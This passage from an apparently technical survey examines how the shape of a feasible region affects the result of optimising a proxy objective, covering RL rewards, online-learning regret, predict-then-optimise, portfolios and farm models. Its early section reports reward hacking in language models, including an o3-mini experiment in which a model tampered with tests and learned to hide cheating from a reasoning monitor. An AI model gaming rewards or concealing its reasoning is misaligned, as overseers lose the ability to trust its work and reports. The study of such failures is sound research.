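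Action values change continuously with the reward. Xu recalls the standard result that changing every reward by at most ε changes each action's long-run value by at most ε/(1 − γ). So if the best action in a state is worth G more than the next best, reward errors smaller than G(1 − γ)/2 cannot change which action is best. This threshold is a counterpart of the vertex margin in units of reward. For G = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, it is only 0.0005.

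Exact ties are rare for randomly drawn rewards, but developers of language models often use rewards that create them. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, note that a flawed evaluator may give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score. A reward that depends only on the final answer makes every route to a correct answer equally good. The policies that reach a correct answer form a face of the polytope, and any small addition to the reward determines which part of that face is best.

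Xu interprets several published experiments as examples of this instability. In one, OpenAI trained o3-mini models on coding tasks with a grader that could not detect tampering with the tests, and attempts to cheat rose to nearly 80%. When the developers also penalised reasoning that a monitor flagged as cheating, the model solved more tasks honestly but also learned to cheat without revealing it in its reasoning. Xu concedes that the size of this change to the reward is unknown. Another example is a penalty of 0.0003 for each token by which an answer misses its target length. A miss of 1,000 tokens lowers the reward by 0.3, nearly a third of the reward for a correct answer. Neither case establishes that a small change in the reward caused a large change in behaviour.

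Xu also ran a controlled experiment with three models, all based on Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, a 72-billion-parameter model that handles text and images. The training prompts covered safety, human values and general tasks, and a separate reward model scored each kind. The first two models differed only in a slight change to the safety reward model. The third used the same reward models as the first, but its training data left out about 200 prompts that human annotators had found hard to classify as unsafe or normal. Xu tested the models on safety and human-value benchmarks unlike the training data, and reports that each change shifted performance considerably.

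This result is suggestive, but Xu says only that the change to the safety reward was slight, so we cannot tell whether the response was out of proportion. The comparison also used only one model of each kind, and Xu notes elsewhere that noise in training often makes repeated runs differ. Removing prompts changes the training data as well as the balance of rewards. Xu acknowledges that the theory still lacks systematic quantitative tests.

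### Experiments from 2026

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) examines which measures of a reward model's accuracy predict how well a language model trained on it will perform. Measures that account for how harmful a ranking error is predicted performance better than those that do not. The pattern held with different prompts, with a different reward model standing in for the true reward, and when another language model judged the responses. This fits the geometry, since two proxies at the same angle from the goal can lead to very different vertices.

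In the legal-reasoning experiment in *Better Call Reward*, the proxy reward averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03 over the second half of training. The drop would not capture this failure, because the true reward had never risen far enough to fall much.

None of these studies varied the curvature of the boundary. Karwowski and colleagues varied the numbers of states and actions, which changes the polytope's dimension and number of vertices but leaves every face flat. Xu and the 2026 experiments varied the rewards or the training data. A direct test would need a problem with continuous actions. For example, the possible average velocities form a disc for a robot that can move in any direction at a limited speed, but a square for one that can move in only four directions. Training both robots on the same goals and proxies, with rewards linear in velocity, would isolate the effect of the region's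 shape.

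## Evidence from repeated decisions, portfolios and planning models

Outside reinforcement learning, people also often optimise an estimate of the true objective. In a few fields, researchers have worked out how the shape of the feasible region or added curvature affects the result.

### Following the leader

In online prediction, a learner chooses an option in each round before seeing that round's objective. The simplest strategy is to follow the leader, which means choosing the option with the best total score over past rounds. The average of the past objectives serves as the proxy. The learner's regret after n rounds is the total score of the best single option in hindsight minus the learner's total.

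In their Theorem 3.3, Huang and colleagues prove that on a smooth region whose principal curvatures are all at least λ,

regret ≤ (2M²/(λL)) (1 + ln n).

M is the greatest length of any round's objective, and L is the shortest length that the running average reaches. The regret is a sum in which round t contributes t times the loss from using the average of the first t − 1 objectives in place of the average of the first t. Adding round t changes the average by at most 2M/t. On a curved region the loss grows with the square of that change, so round t contributes at most 2M²/(λLt). The sum of 1/t up to n is about ln n, so the regret grows at most logarithmically. Huang and colleagues also show that on an ellipse no strategy can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than this.

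On a polytope, a round adds to the regret only if it changes the leader. Suppose the objectives are independent draws from one distribution, and the optimum for their mean stays the same as long as no weight changes by more than r, a version of the vertex margin in raw weights. The probability that the average of t draws differs from the mean by more than r in any weight falls exponentially with t, so the leader soon stops changing. Corollary 3.9 therefore bounds the expected regret independently of the number of rounds, though the bound grows like 1/r² as r shrinks.

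A flat-sided region can thus be safer than a curved one. One example compares the disc of radius 5 with the rectangle with corners (±5, ±1), where each round's objective is either (1, 1) or (−1, 1). The learner knows the weight on y, estimates the weight on x from past rounds, and breaks ties at random. The table gives the expected total loss compared with always choosing the mean objective's optimum.

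| Mean objective | Rounds | Disc | Rectangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1) | 1,000 | 10.5 | 10 |
| (0.5, 1) | 1,000,000 | 20 | 10 |
| (0.01, 1) | 1,000 | 16 | 42 |
| (0.01, 1) | 1,000,000 | 33 | 500 |

With the mean (0.5, 1), the learner on the rectangle picks the wrong corner in only two rounds on average, almost always early, and loses 5 each time. On the disc, the estimate is never exactly right, so the learner loses a little in every round, and its total loss exceeds the rectangle's after about 700 rounds. With the mean (0.01, 1), the learner on the rectangle needs thousands of rounds to determine which sign is more common. It picks the wrong corner about 5,000 times and loses 0.1 each time.

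The guarantee for polytopes requires random data, but the guarantee for curved regions holds for any sequence whose average stays away from zero. Suppose an opponent chooses the weight on x by tossing a fair coin. No strategy can expect to gain anything from x, but by chance one sign comes up more often, and the corner matching that sign looks better in hindsight. After a million rounds, the expected regret is about 4,000 on the rectangle, compared with about 36 on the disc for a learner who follows the leader.

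Flajolet and Jaillet (2014), in *No-Regret Learnability for Piecewise Linear Losses*, prove that an opponent can do this on every polyhedron. The regret grows at least in proportion to √n, unless a single option is best against everything the opponent can choose. The opponent makes two options tie on average, which puts the mean objective on a wall of the normal fan. A curved region has no such walls, and regret from following the leader grows more slowly than √n there, provided that no average of the opponent's possible objectives is zero.

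Curvature does not prevent large regret when the average objective can come close to zero. In one of Huang and colleagues' simulations on a four-dimensional ellipsoid, only the first attribute matters. Its weight is 0.9 in the first round and then alternates between −1 and 1. The running total therefore switches between 0.9 and −0.1, so the leader is on the wrong side in every later round and the regret grows in proportion to n. In another 100 simulations of 2,500 rounds with random objectives, the regret grew logarithmically when the mean objective had length 0.1, and like √n when it was zero.

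When objectives are random, logarithmic regret does not require the whole boundary to be curved. In *Fast Rates in Online Convex Optimization by Exploiting the Curvature of Feasible Sets*, Tsuchiya and Ito (2024) obtain it if some ball encloses the region and touches it at the optimum, with the goal's gradient there pointing straight out of the ball. Their algorithms are more elaborate than following the leader. A corner meets the condition if the goal lies strictly inside its normal cone. The regret bound is proportional to the ball's radius. On the rectangle, the smallest such ball has a radius of 11 for the goal (0.5, 1) and 500 for (0.01, 1), so a goal near the edge of the normal cone weakens the bound, just as low curvature does.

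Tsuchiya and Ito also cover uniformly convex regions, which lie between curved and flat regions. Apart from logarithmic factors, the regret grows no faster than n^((q−2)/(2(q−1))), where q is the exponent of uniform convexity. This bound is n^(1/3) for q = 4 and approaches √n as q increases.

### Learning to predict costs

A planner who predicts costs and then optimises would ideally train the prediction model on the loss its decisions cause. On a polytope, however, that loss is piecewise constant in the prediction, so its gradient is zero wherever it exists and can't guide training. Elmachtoub and Grigas designed a substitute loss, SPO+, that is convex in the prediction. If the costs are distributed symmetrically and continuously around their mean, and the decision problem has a unique optimum at the mean cost, predicting the mean minimises the expected SPO+ loss.

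Liu and Grigas (2021), in *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method*, calculate how close the average SPO+ error must be to its minimum to guarantee an average decision loss below ε. This gap must be of order ε² on a polyhedron, for small ε, but can be of order ε on a curved region defined by an upper limit on a smooth, strongly convex function. Constants aside, keeping the decision loss below 0.01 requires a gap of 0.0001 on the polyhedron and 0.01 on the curved region.

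On a polyhedron, a training error that looks negligible can accompany a much larger decision loss. Suppose the prediction is wrong by a small amount Δ. Realised costs scatter around their mean, and the prediction error affects SPO+ only when they fall near a wall. This happens in a share of cases proportional to Δ, and each such case adds an amount proportional to Δ, so the average training error is proportional to Δ². But if the mean itself lies close to a wall, the decision can jump, and the decision loss is then proportional to Δ. On a curved region, the training error and the decision loss are both proportional to Δ².

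With n training examples, the guaranteed bound on decision loss falls like 1/√n on curved regions but only like 1/n^(1/4) on polyhedra. Halving the bound therefore takes four times as much data on curved regions and sixteen times as much on polyhedra.

These are guarantees, so polyhedra may do better in practice. Liu and Grigas note that Hu and colleagues had proved a rate of 1/√n for polyhedra using ordinary squared error, but leave open whether SPO+ can match it. The two theorems also make different assumptions about the cost distribution, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of shape.

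In one experiment, Liu and Grigas changed the shape of the feasible region. The task was to assign each case to one of ten ordered classes, with a penalty equal to the distance from the correct class. The feasible region was a simplex with one corner per class. They used SPO+ to train some models on the simplex and others on a curved region inside it, then tested all of them on the simplex. Over 50 trials, the models trained on the curved region tended to do better when training data were scarce, because the curvature steadied the learning. The models trained on the simplex gradually overtook them as the data increased, because the error from training on the wrong region came to outweigh that benefit.

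### Portfolios

The mean-variance method of choosing investments maximises expected return minus a penalty for variance. Investors have to estimate the expected returns, and the estimates are notoriously poor. Best and Grauer (1991), in *On the Sensitivity of Mean-Variance-Efficient Portfolios to Changes in Asset Means*, tested how the chosen portfolio responds when one asset's expected return changes. When no holding could be negative, a surprisingly small increase drove half the securities out of the portfolio but hardly changed the portfolio's expected return and standard deviation.

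The feasible region here has flat sides, because the holdings must add up to the budget and none may be negative. The variance penalty adds some curvature, so the holdings do not jump when the expected returns change. *Sensitivity Analysis for Mean-Variance Portfolio Problems* shows that the optimal portfolio is a piecewise linear function of those returns. But the curvature is very weak between assets that behave almost alike, because swapping one for the other barely affects the variance.

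If two assets each have an expected return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20%, and their returns have a correlation of 0.99, an investor who maximises expected return minus 1.25 times the variance holds half of each. If the estimate for the first asset rises to 8.1%, the optimum moves to 100% in that asset, while the portfolio's standard deviation rises only from 19.95% to 20%. If the new estimate is wrong and both expected returns are still 8%, the loss is equivalent to 0.025 percentage points of return.

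Best and Grauer found that when the budget was the only constraint, the portfolio's expected return and variance could also be extremely sensitive. Without a ban on negative holdings, the region is unbounded, so it places no limit on the displacement. In the two-asset example, an estimate of 9% for the first asset leads to holdings of 550% in that asset and −450% in the other. If both assets actually return 8%, the loss is 2.5 percentage points. With the ban, the loss from the same error is only 0.025 points.

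Best and Grauer's result is therefore good evidence that a large displacement can cause almost no loss, at least when only one estimate changes and the region is bounded. It does not show that estimation errors are harmless in real investing, where all the estimates are wrong at once. *Massaging Mean-Variance Inputs* tested monthly allocations among stock, bond and cash indexes from several countries in the 1980s, without the usual constraints. Stein estimation, which pulls the estimates towards a common value, produced higher average returns, lower variance and more final wealth than the raw estimates did, so the errors in the raw estimates had evidently hurt performance.

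### Farm plans

Agricultural economists use optimisation models to predict how farmers will respond to prices and policies. In a linear model, each crop earns a fixed net return per acre, and the optimum is normally a vertex. The number of crops grown at a vertex cannot exceed the number of binding constraints. If only land is scarce, the optimal plan therefore contains a single crop, whereas real farms usually grow several.

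Modellers used to correct this by limiting each crop's acreage, but such limits also prevent the model from responding to a new policy. Howitt (1995), in *Positive Mathematical Programming*, instead makes a crop's cost per acre rise with its acreage. This is plausible because farmers plant the most suitable land first and have limited machinery and management time.

An earlier working paper of the same title explains the method with a farm of 5 acres, where the farmer grows 3 acres of wheat and 2 of oats although wheat is more profitable. Howitt first solves the linear model with each crop capped at very slightly more than its observed acreage. The solution gives m, the amount another acre of wheat would be worth if the cap allowed it. He then replaces wheat's constant cost per acre with a marginal cost that rises by 2m/3 with each acre, where 3 is the observed acreage, and sets its starting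 level so that the average cost at 3 acres stays the same. Once he removes the caps, the model's optimal plan has 3 acres of wheat.

If wheat earns $110 per acre and oats earn $100, m is $10. The marginal return from wheat then falls by $6.67 with each additional acre and reaches $100 at 3 acres.

| Change in wheat's return per acre | Wheat in the linear model | Wheat in Howitt's model |
|---|---|---|
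| none | 5 acres | 3 acres |
| −$5 | 5 acres | 2.25 acres |
| −$9 | 5 acres | 1.65 acres |
| −$11 | 0 acres | 1.35 acres |

Between the last two rows, wheat acreage falls to zero in the linear model but by only 0.3 acres in Howitt's. If a planner underestimates wheat's return by $11, the loss is $50 out of $550 in the linear model and $9 out of $530 in Howitt's.

Howitt's own evidence is about acreage, not income, so it bears on displacement but gives little information about loss. He cites a review of five linear-programming and similar models of farm sectors, whose predictions for production and acreage were off by 7% to 14%. Economists who applied his method to one of these models matched the base year exactly, but this doesn't test the theory, because the method sets the cost curve to produce that match. A better sign is that the fitted parameters stayed consistent over the seven calibration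 years.

The added curvature is also weakest when the two crops earn nearly the same, which is when it is most needed. If wheat earned only $1 more than oats, m would be $1, and each further dollar of change would move 1.5 acres instead of 0.15. Howitt recognises this problem and recommends using outside estimates of how strongly farmers respond to prices whenever the calibrated response is implausibly large.
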